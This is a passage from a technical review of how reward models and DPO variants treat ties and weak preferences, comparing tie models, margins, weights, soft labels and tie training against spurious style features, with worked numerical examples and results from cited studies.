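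For near-ties in creative writing, though, underestimating the gap may be the safer error, because optimisation will enlarge whatever gap remains. The error could also go the other way if readers don't break ties at random. For example, if typicality bias led eight of the eleven abstainers to choose the ornate opening, it would get 16 of the 25 forced votes, and the Bradley-Terry gap would be 0.58, almost three times the Rao-Kupper estimate.

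In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 to find ties in HH-RLHF. Llama labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labelled 3,553. The researchers then trained models on samples with different proportions of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a version with a tie outcome. The tie version's advantage grew with the proportion of ties and was clear when the sample contained only ties.

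This last result is weaker evidence about learning from ties than it seems. If training starts from the reference model, as is usual, every gap starts at zero, so a sample containing only ties leaves the tie version unchanged. The comparison is then between the original model and one that DPO has trained on arbitrary winners. It shows that training on those winners does harm, which is also a reason to discard the tied pairs.

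### Language models trained with ties

The translation and summarisation experiments in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* are the fairer comparison because they test tie models against DPO with the ties removed. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO, trained on both clear and tied pairs, reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but stayed closer to the starting model.

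The tie versions also gave closer scores to texts of equal quality. On new tied translations, the standard deviation of the score gaps fell from 13.2 to 1.3 with Rao-Kupper and 2.0 with Davidson. The researchers then used the gaps to classify new pairs as clear or tied. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 71.7% on tied pairs but fell from 87.1% to 74.5% on clear pairs. This is the best evidence here that ties can teach a model something it would miss if developers discarded them. For a writing model, avoiding extreme preferences between equally good texts could matter more than a small gain in average quality. However, the ties came from an automatic metric and a DPO model, not from human judgements.

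The method in *TODO* is also a version of DPO based on Rao-Kupper. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on samples of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, with α fixed at 0.5. They measured the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Ties in the training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
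| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in every row, but its largest advantage was with Mistral and no ties. There, TODO differs from DPO only by subtracting a fixed threshold from every gap, so the tie outcome cannot explain the gain. Adding ties barely changed TODO's scores, except for the drop for Mistral at 30%. The models had scored 69.3 and 71.1 before preference training, so neither method improved Llama 3 much on these tests.

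Guo and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where 17% of the training pairs were ties. TODO with ties predicted the winner in 78.5% of new pairs, compared with 77.5% for DPO without ties and 76.3% for DPO with them. The 78.5% figure matches the appendix result for α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, accuracy was 77.9% with ties and 77.5% without. The results for human ties therefore agree with those for machine-made ties, but the gain over discarding ties is at most about one percentage point.

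Guo and colleagues suggest that TODO also does well because it learns the content and format of both tied responses, but the loss gives little support to this explanation. For a tie, the gradient is zero when the gap is zero, and otherwise it raises the probability of one response while lowering the other's. Because it never directly raises both, a tie between two good jokes does not teach the model to write more jokes like either of them.

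Outside language, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared excluding ties with giving them a target of 0.5. It trained models to predict what happens after a move in a maze and two puzzle games, using 10,000 comparisons between possible outcomes. A program chose the outcome closer to the correct one and called a tie when the errors were identical. Across the three games and two methods of choosing comparisons, neither treatment of ties was consistently better. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. Most differences were within the margin of error. The study did not use Rao-Kupper or Davidson, and its ties were exact, so it is weak evidence about readers who hesitate between two stories.

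### One tie parameter for every genre

These studies trained and tested models on translation, summaries, general assistant answers or puzzles, and none focused on creative writing. UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena contain varied requests, and MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark that Guo and colleagues used, includes writing questions. But the main results combine these with other tasks, so they do not show whether a tie model improves stories, poems or jokes.

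The language studies also set one tie parameter for all prompts. In the Rao-Kupper model, this fixes the highest possible tie rate, which occurs when the gap is zero:

(θ − 1) / (θ + 1)

The translation and summarisation experiments assumed a maximum tie probability of 50%, while Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5, which gives 67%. In TODO, α = 0.5 gives only 24% and α = 0.1 gives 5%, although 17% of the Arena training pairs were ties. Guo and colleagues chose α mainly to keep the losses in a workable range. The parameter can therefore help training even if it doesn't reflect how often readers find two texts equal.

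A shared tie parameter also distorts reward gaps when tie rates differ by genre. Suppose 100 readers compare two jokes and split 48 to 32, with 20 ties. Another 100 compare two haiku and split 24 to 16, with 60 ties. The decisive votes divide 60–40 in both cases, so Davidson's model gives each pair a gap of 0.41 when fitted separately. With a single tie parameter, the best fit predicts about 40% ties for both pairs and gives a gap of 0.54 for the jokes and 0.27 for the haiku. Optimisation at the same β would then shift the log-odds twice as far for the jokes as for the haiku, even though readers who chose a side split 60–40 in both genres.

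Developers could fit a separate tie parameter for each genre, but they would need to know why the tie rates differ. Readers may call more ties on haiku because they feel less qualified to judge poetry, or because the haiku in the dataset are closer in quality. A separate parameter makes sense in the first case, but in the second it could hide evidence that the gaps in quality are small. To distinguish the two cases, developers could include pairs in each genre that differ only by a trivial change, such as one synonym. The tie rate on these pairs would show how often readers call a tie when the gap is close to zero.

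Tie models also fit contested pairs poorly. If 25 readers with firm tastes split 13 to 12 and nobody calls a tie, the gap between the two responses' scores is close to zero. Under a Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2.59, about 44% of readers would call a tie at that gap, and the chance that none of the 25 would is about one in two million. A model that also predicts how widely opinions vary, like the one in *Diverging Preferences*, can represent such a pair better.

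## Weights, margins and soft labels for weak preferences

Tie models use readers' abstentions, but they count every win the same, whether the reader loved the chosen text or barely preferred it. Developers who have graded preferences, or a vote share from several readers, can put that information into the loss by multiplying a pair's loss by a weight, subtracting a margin from its reward gap, or replacing the win with a soft label. Each method is meant to make weak preferences count for less than strong ones, but a near-tie with a small margin still pushes scores apart as hard as it would with no margin.

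### The three losses at a near-tie

With Δ as the chosen text's score minus the other text's score, the losses are

Weight: L = −w × log σ(Δ)

Margin: L = −log σ(Δ − m)

Soft label: L = −p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ)

Setting w = 1, m = 0 or p = 1 gives the ordinary logistic loss. The derivatives give the push on the gap:

Weight: w × (1 − σ(Δ))

Margin: 1 − σ(Δ − m)

Soft label: p − σ(Δ)

For the ferry openings, 14 of 25 readers chose the ornate one, so the soft label is 0.56. A weight or margin needs a measure of agreement instead. Padmakumar and colleagues use the distance from an even split, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

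|14 − 12.5| / 12.5 = 0.12

A unanimous pair gets 1. The table shows the push on the gap if the dataset stores a single result for the pair, "ornate wins". Negative numbers mean the gap narrows.

| Gap (ornate minus plain) | Ordinary loss | Margin of 0.12 | Weight of 0.12 | Soft label of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.24 | +0.44 | +0.47 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.29 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
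| 3 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.39 |

A small margin on a near-tied pair pushes the two scores apart slightly harder than the ordinary loss does. For a unanimous pair with a margin of 1, the push is 0.73 when the score gap is zero, so the near-tie loses some influence relative to clear pairs. But no positive margin can make the near-tie's own push weaker than it is under the ordinary loss, and a margin of zero is the same as the ordinary loss.

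The weight cuts a near-tied pair's push by 88% at every reward gap but never removes it. If 100 near-tied pairs all favour ornament, their combined push at a gap of zero equals that of 12 clear pairs, which may be enough to teach the model to prefer ornament.

The soft label starts with the same small push and stops widening the gap at 0.24, which matches the readers' votes. If training on other pairs has already opened a wider gap, the soft label narrows it. Using the soft label has the same effect as keeping all 25 votes in the data.

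### Margins from graded preferences

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, introduced the margin loss for reward models, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model that used it. Annotators graded each preference, and the developers tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model agreed with the annotator, by grade:

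| Margins, strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains are small, and they are largest for clear preferences. The weakest grade has a margin of zero in both sets, so those pairs still have the full gradient of 0.50 when the two responses have equal scores. These pairs also became more common with each batch of data, because better chat models produced responses that annotators found harder to choose between.

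Margins also made the reward model's scores more extreme. The scores split into a high group and a low group, and larger margins made the split sharper. The Llama 2 developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. This concern applies directly to a writing model because optimisation divides every gap between scores by β.

Margins can also exaggerate a contested pair. Suppose each of the 25 ferry readers calls their own choice "significantly better", and each vote enters the data separately with Llama 2's larger margin of 3. The pushes from the two camps balance when

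0.56 × σ(3 − Δ) = 0.44 × σ(3 + Δ)

This happens at a gap of 1.74, which corresponds to 85% support for the ornate opening under the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying every vote by a weight of 3 would leave the balance at 0.24, because it scales the votes on both sides equally.

Meta later dropped the margin because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew.

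### Offsets that can be negative

A margin does protect against near-ties if it can fall below zero. Amini and colleagues apply margins to DPO and call them offsets. Where each response has a numerical score, they set the offset to the logarithm of the difference d between the two scores. At a gap of zero the push is then

σ(log d) = d / (1 + d)

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores two positive film reviews 1.95 and 1.85. The difference is 0.1, so the offset is −2.3 and the push is only 0.09. A difference of 1 gives the ordinary push of 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.67.

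Whether this helps depends on the scale of the scores. In the summarisation experiment, people graded each summary from 1 to 7. With whole-number grades, the smallest difference between unequal grades is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the closest pairs got the same loss as in ordinary DPO. Dividing the grades by 6 before taking the logarithm would have reduced the push for a one-point difference to 0.14. The offset method won 48% to 62% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, depending on how randomly the models sampled their text. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, which used 100 prompts at each setting.

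The film-review experiment gives some support for using the logarithm. Models trained with it reached an average reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while models trained with the raw difference as the offset needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. But the logarithm also shrinks the largest offsets, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the weaker push on close pairs.

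*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* retested both kinds of margin on HelpSteer3-Preference. A separate reward model compared the results with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts:

| Method | Win rate, 1-billion-parameter model | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for each grade | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Amini and colleagues' offset | 51.4% | 52.8% |

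Only the 54.8% result is clearly above 50%, with a 95% interval from 51.4% to 58.2%. Each result comes from one training run, and the intervals don't include variation between runs.

### A margin from simulated disagreement

Padmakumar and colleagues designed their margin for subjective prompts. Most datasets have one human label per pair, and collecting more would be expensive, so they used a language model to simulate a group of annotators. Llama 3 70B Instruct judged each training pair ten times, with random sampling to make the answers vary. The margin ranged from 0 for a five–five split to 1 for ten identical answers. The human label still determined which response was treated as preferred.

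They then trained a reward model with these margins and tested it on the 150 pairs described earlier, which vary along two dimensions of subjectivity: the number of acceptable answers and whether the responses are paraphrases. The table shows the correlation between the model's predictions and the three annotators' estimates of people's preferences:

| Test pairs | Number | Existing reward model | Trained with margins |
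|---|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 |

On prompts with several acceptable answers, the average error also fell, from 26 percentage points to 23. Results varied across the six source datasets, which each supplied 25 pairs. The correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM and from 0.468 to 0.585 on summaries, but fell from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT, a set of answers to factual questions.

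With 106 pairs, a correlation of 0.572 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.69. Both models judged the same pairs, so the uncertainty about their difference should be smaller, but the paper gives no interval for it. The counts for some smaller subsets are also inconsistent. Among 100 pairs from the training datasets, the paper lists 66 with several acceptable answers and 40 with one correct answer, which total 106.

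The comparison also lacks a proper control. The existing reward model was a public one from the Open Assistant project. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own version on the same data but chose its learning rate through a separate search, so part of the improvement could come from the new training run. A second model trained the same way with every margin set to zero would have isolated the effect of the margins.

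They describe the margin as regularisation, but it can only increase the gradient from a pair. If it did cause the improvement, it probably worked by widening the score gaps on clear pairs, which would make the near-ties look closer by comparison.

The simulated votes are also doubtful evidence of human disagreement. Ten answers from one model mainly show how consistent that model is. If Llama always prefers the ornate ferry opening, the pair gets a margin of 1, however divided people are. A judge that chose at random would split five–five only about a quarter of the time, and its average margin would be 0.25 instead of zero. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can approximate the variety of human preferences, and that synthetic votes may misrepresent groups of users.

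Another weakness of the formula is that it measures how far the simulated votes are from an even split but ignores which response they favour. If a person chose the plain opening and all ten simulated votes went to the ornate one, the margin would be 1, and the loss would push hardest towards a label that every simulated annotator rejected. A soft label made from the same votes and the human label would weaken or reverse that push.

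### Weights from graded preferences

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared a margin with a weight on the same graded data. Their scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They liken this to showing the model stronger preferences more often.

They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. Some models started from an ordinary chat model and others from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings:

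| Loss | Score from a chat model | Score from a rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both cases, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. For each loss, Wang and colleagues reported the training checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so differences this small could be partly due to that selection.

They suggest that the margin loss may damage correct predictions. If the model already puts the better response ahead by 1 and annotators called it "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is only 0.94. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, which has a similar magnitude in both cases (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss), and both losses push the model towards a wider gap. The losses differ more on serious mistakes. When the model puts the worse response ahead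 by 3, the slope's magnitude is almost 1 for the margin loss and 2.86 for the scaled loss.

The losses also treat slight preferences differently. When the reward model scores both responses equally, a "slightly better" pair produces a gradient 77% as large as a "much better" pair does under the margin loss, but only a third as large under the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues expect this smaller influence to make the scaled loss more robust, since annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences.

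They had already removed the 22% of pairs whose grades averaged to about zero, in effect giving those pairs a weight of zero, so their experiment did not test the loss on the weakest preferences. RewardBench could not have shown whether removing near-ties helps with matters of taste, because each of its pairs has an accepted winner.

### Newer ways to use preference strength

A grade of 3 may not mean a preference three times as strong as a grade of 1, and annotators use scales differently. *ResponseRank* avoids these problems by using only the order of the grades, within groups of comparisons whose grades can fairly be compared, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the pairs in each group from strongest preference to weakest. Training then favours larger reward gaps for pairs higher in the ranking, and positive gaps for all of them.

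For a group of one strong and one weak preference, with both reward gaps at zero, the size of the method's loss gradient is 0.67 for the strong pair and 0.17 for the weak one. A pair alone in its group gets the ordinary 0.50, so the method reduces the gradient on a near-tie only if the group includes stronger preferences. In simulations with invented response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Weak preferences in those simulations came from real underlying differences, which may not be true when a reader picks between two equally good jokes.

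*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* adds a scale q for each prompt to the margin loss:

L = −log σ((Δ − m) / q)

A larger q represents noisier judgements. With no margin and a gap of zero, the push is 0.5/q. The researchers keep q between 0.5 and 2, so this push is between 0.25 and 1.

To estimate q, they trained five preliminary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured how well each model's gaps matched the margins on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. They also divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length. On 800 prompts, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO in 65.3% of comparisons. The same method with q fixed at 1 won 56.6%, which suggests that the scale helped.

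However, the scale does not directly measure disagreement between readers. The researchers note that a high value can also reflect a difficult task, an unclear prompt or errors by the preliminary models. All pairs from one prompt share the same q, so q cannot distinguish a near-tie between two good ferry openings from a clear choice between a good one and a dull one. Most prompts in the training data also had only one pair of responses, which the researchers prove is not enough on its own to determine a prompt's scale.

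### Soft labels and label smoothing

Label smoothing is the simplest kind of soft label. It gives every chosen response the same target, such as 0.9, to allow for a fixed rate of labelling errors. The reward gap for each pair then stops growing at ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, instead of growing without limit as it does under the ordinary loss. But for the ferry openings, 2.20 is still nine times the gap that matches the votes. The target has to vary between pairs to reflect the strength of preference.

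Estimating a separate target for each pair requires several votes. Three readers can produce only four shares: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. When all three agree, as they would about a quarter of the time on the ferry openings, the soft label is the same as an ordinary win or loss. A standard way to soften these extremes is to add one imaginary vote for each side, which turns a 3–0 result into 4/5 and limits the gap to 1.39.

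Sampling errors in soft labels tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, because a small panel's vote share is right on average. Agreement weights are not right on average. A panel of three cannot split evenly, so its weight is either 1/3 or 1. For two equally good texts, the weight averages 0.5 when it should be zero. Soft labels are therefore the better choice for small panels.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues against soft labels in DPO, objecting that a target of 0.5 causes unnecessary updates to force the two texts to be equally likely. This is not quite right, because a target of 0.5 corresponds to a reward gap of zero, which in DPO means the model keeps its original odds between the texts. If the starting model wrote an ornate opening three times as often as a plain one, the target would preserve that ratio. For a near-tie, this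 is useful protection against preferences learned from other pairs.

The paper proposes multiplying the gap inside the loss by 2p − 1:

L = −log σ((2p − 1) × Δ)

For the ferry openings, the multiplier is 0.12 and the push at a gap of zero is 0.06, the same as with a weight. But the push fades much more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 3 it is still 0.05, about the same as under the ordinary loss. The method ignores exact ties. For other small preferences, it slows the growth of the gap but sets no limit on it.

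The same paper argues more broadly that matching people's preferences exactly may not produce the best text. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, most of the training data came from two clusters, one of which had low rewards. With soft labels, the model reproduced the data accurately, but its most likely action was in the low-reward cluster. The ordinary loss and the proposed one shifted more probability towards high-reward actions. The paper also reports that the proposed loss did better than soft labels on summaries, assistant answers and plans, especially when most preferences were moderate.

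This objection is reasonable when a system gives one answer and some answers are objectively better. It is weaker for near-ties in fiction, where shifting probability towards the slightly preferred style turns a 56% preference into a uniform one. The language experiments also took their soft labels from a model, PaLM 2-L, and did not measure variety in creative writing.

### Ordinal feedback and tied samples

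In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) convert graded preferences into soft labels: 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". Training on a "slightly better" label therefore stops widening the reward gap between the two responses once it reaches ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

The method assumes that the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers the first text. To make this more likely, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Without this instruction, annotators may use the label to describe how strongly they feel. If 14 ferry readers found the ornate opening slightly better and 11 found the plain one slightly better, the average label would be 0.53, although 56% of them preferred the ornate opening.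 This would halve the measured gap between the two openings. With the instruction, annotators have to guess other people's tastes, and they may assume that most people share their own.

If the assumption holds, finer grades make the labels less noisy without changing their average, and Liu and colleagues prove that a model then has less opportunity to fit noise. The benefit can be large for near-ties. When the true share is 0.56, win-or-loss labels have a variance of 0.246. If annotators instead answered "same" 88% of the time and "better" 12% of the time, the average would still be 0.56, but the variance would fall to 0.026. Real readers are less consistent. The ferry readers who could abstain split eight, six and eleven, which gives a variance of 0.138.

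Liu and colleagues tested the method by training two small reward models on a public preference dataset. They converted preference probabilities from a larger reward model into labels with two, three or five levels. With five levels instead of two, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset rose by less than half a point.

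A second experiment varied the share of ties, with a target of 0.5, while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Tied pairs | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
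| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Replacing some clear pairs with ties helped on the held-out pairs. The RewardBench results are mixed, and most of the changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every text the same score.

Training with ties affected the models' predicted probabilities much more than their accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured the probabilities with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and would be 0.69 for a model that always predicted 50%. Without ties, it was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, so both models' probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though they usually picked the right winner. With 25% ties, it fell to 0.33 and 0.60. For a writing model, these probabilities may matter more than accuracy, because optimisation depends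 on the size of the gaps between reward scores. But the ties again came from a reward model, so the experiment does not show how human ties on stories would affect training.

### Majority taste and contested pairs

Weighting by agreement treats a firm split between readers the same as indifference. Even if all 25 ferry readers have strong preferences, their 14 to 11 split gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. The model then learns mainly from pairs on which readers agree, and it may also favor the style that wins those pairs when it scores contested ones. When the split is 20 to 5, the pair gets a weight of 0.6 and a single label for the majority's choice, so the five dissenting votes disappear from the data. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of representing minority views fairly.

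Weighting can play down a minority's distinctive preferences even in a method meant to serve minorities. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for minority groups but uses a global reward model to weight their preferences. The further the global model scores the response that minority annotators rejected above the one they chose, the less weight the pair gets. The stated aim is to reduce the influence of outliers while still learning distinctive preferences. But if a community prefers plain prose and the global model scores ornate prose higher, the method gives the least weight to the choices that set the community apart.

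Pleasing the most people is a better reason to follow the majority's choice for a single request than for a model that writes many stories, as explained earlier.

Soft labels partly answer the objection. They keep the minority's share in the target, and an even split holds the reward gap near zero instead of letting other pairs determine it. But the writing model may still rarely produce the style the minority prefers. A split of 20 to 5 gives a reward gap of 1.39. If the model starts out writing both styles equally often, optimisation at β = 0.1 turns that gap into odds of about a million to one in favour of the majority's style.

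Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by their own consistency instead of their agreement with others:

L = sum over annotators of (reliability × that annotator's loss)

The reliability score combines checks such as whether an annotator makes the same choice later, or when the wording or order changes. An annotator who always prefers plain prose would keep full weight, even if everyone else disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest dividing the variation in ratings into a part caused by inconsistent answers and a part caused by disagreement between consistent annotators, which would separate contested pairs from unreliable ones.

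This requires repeated comparisons and has the same weaknesses as filtering out inconsistent annotators: it can give too much weight to a spurious preference that is consistent and too little to honest indifference. To keep the indifference, developers could record a tie, with a target of 0.5, whenever a reader who passes the attention checks reverses a choice. They could give firm choices full weight, whichever text the reader favours. The 25 firm ferry readers would then produce a gap of 0.24, and 25 readers who all reversed their choices would produce a gap of zero.

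## Training on ties to make the model ignore style

In tie training, developers use ties to teach a reward model which differences between texts should not affect the score. If readers find the ornate and plain ferry openings equally good, the difference in ornament should not change the score. A reward model uses the same parameters for every text, so learning this from enough tied pairs should also weaken its preference for ornament in other texts. Tie training works with the ordinary loss.

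### How a style gains weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model learns to reward features unrelated to quality. The paper describes each text by a list of features and assumes that the text's score is a weighted sum of them. Two features, quality and ornament, are enough to show the result.

For each training pair, let c be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let s be the same difference in ornament. Write μc and μs for the averages of c and s over all pairs, and Scc, Sss and Scs for the averages of c², s² and c × s. While the reward gaps are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the best-fitting weights solve two linear equations. The solution for ornament is

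weight on ornament = 2 × (μs − μc × Scs/Scc) / (Sss − Scs²/Scc)

where the weight is the amount that one unit of ornament adds to the reward gap.

μs is the mean bias, which is positive when winners are more ornate than losers on average. Suppose ornament has no relation to quality, every pair differs by one unit of ornament, and the more ornate text wins 56% of the time. Then μs is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, and the weight is 0.24, the same as the gap between the ferry openings.

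The other term in the numerator comes from the correlation between ornament and quality. When ornate texts also tend to be better, ornament and quality both help predict which text wins, so the model may split the weight between them. Moya and colleagues call this leakage and prove that ornament "generically" gets some weight if either the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero.

The word "generically" is needed because the two terms in the numerator can cancel. Suppose the winner is always one unit better, but is one unit more ornate in 80% of pairs and one unit less ornate in the rest. Then μc is 1, while μs and Scs are both 0.6, so the numerator is zero. In this case, quality fully explains why ornate texts win, and a fully trained model would ignore ornament.

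In practice, a model may still rely on ornament in this case. Early in training, each weight grows in proportion to its feature's average difference, so ornament gains 60% as much weight as quality. Developers often stop after one pass over the data, which may be too soon for the ornament weight to cancel out. The cancellation also requires the model to detect quality perfectly. If it misses some of what makes a story good, ornament still helps predict the rest.

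As with the shared leanings described earlier, more data of the same kind does not change the result, because the formula contains only averages. The result does harm when style relates to quality differently than it did in the training data. For example, a model trained mostly on literary fiction, where the better texts happened to be ornate, could choose badly among stories for young children.

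### Labelling a tie both ways

Suppose a tied pair enters the data twice, once with each text as the winner. The average loss is

L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

and its derivative is σ(Δ) − ½, which is zero only when the gap Δ is zero. This is the same loss as a soft label of 0.5. The next table shows why the two labels do not simply cancel. Positive numbers mean that the gap moves in favour of the ornate text.

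| Gap (ornate minus plain) | Push from "ornate wins" | Push from "plain wins" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.24 | +0.44 | −0.56 | −0.06 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.45 |

A model that already scores the ornate text higher changes little when a label agrees with it and a lot when a label disagrees. The average update therefore always shrinks the model's preference for ornate text, and reaches zero when that preference is gone.

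Moya and colleagues give each tie one random label, which on average has the same effect as including the tie in both orders. With few ties, random labels may favour one style by chance, and including both orders avoids this. Always labelling the same kind of text the winner would add the bias that the ties are meant to remove.

If the tied texts have equal quality, the push changes only the weight on ornament. Ordinary pairs continue to push that weight up, so the result depends on the mixture. When ornament is unrelated to quality, the fraction of the original weight that remains is

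αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, V is the average squared difference in ornament in those pairs, and T is the same average for the ties. Moya and colleagues prove that this fraction is an upper limit for features that do correlate with quality, under an extra assumption that rules out badly chosen ties.

The table applies the formula to the ferry gap of 0.24. The "ornate share" is how often a model that started at 50% would write ornate openings after optimisation at β = 0.1.

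| Ties in the data | Weight left, T = V | Ornate share | Weight left, T = 5V | Ornate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 64% | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 17% | 60% |

Ties between texts that contrast strongly in style reduce the model's weight on style much more than ties between similar texts. In simulations with a linear model and T = 5V, the measured reduction followed the formula closely. Optimisation still magnifies the small style preference that remains.

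### Hotels with misleading details

Moya and colleagues then tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to choose the better of two invented hotels. A formula set each hotel's true value from facts such as its price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value. In the training data, however, better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and so on, with a correlation of 0.99.

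The researchers trained one model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. For others, they added enough ties to make up 30% of the data, each between two hotels of nearly equal value with a random winner. In the informative ties, one hotel had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other the least impressive. In the uninformative ties, these details followed true value as usual, so the two hotels looked much alike. The table gives accuracy on new pairs:

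| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering it on pairs like those in training. Adding ties also increased the total amount of training data, but both kinds of tie added the same amount, and accuracy in the reversed test was almost ten points higher with the informative ones. The contrast between the tied hotels therefore mattered, as the theory predicts. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy in the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

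The model trained on informative ties still relied somewhat on the misleading details. It did best when those details pointed to the right answer, whereas a model that ignored them would do equally well in all three tests if the hotels were equally hard to tell apart.

In a second experiment, the researchers passed the real and misleading features through a fixed random network, so every number the reward model received was a blend of the two. A small neural network trained on ordinary pairs was right only about 25% of the time when the correlation was reversed, which is worse than guessing. This barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though the benefit appeared only with larger training sets. The accuracy gap between pairs where the misleading features agreed with quality and pairs where they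 conflicted with it fell from about 70 points to 45.

### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both texts the same score, so using every available tie wastes effort. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs and use it to score a pool of ties. They keep the ties with the largest score gaps, whichever text scores higher, and train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

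A large gap is a useful guide for two reasons. It makes the corrective push stronger, and it suggests that the tied texts differ in the features on which the model relies most. If the differences between tied texts follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

where m is the gap. This is zero for a gap of zero and grows with the size of the gap in either direction.

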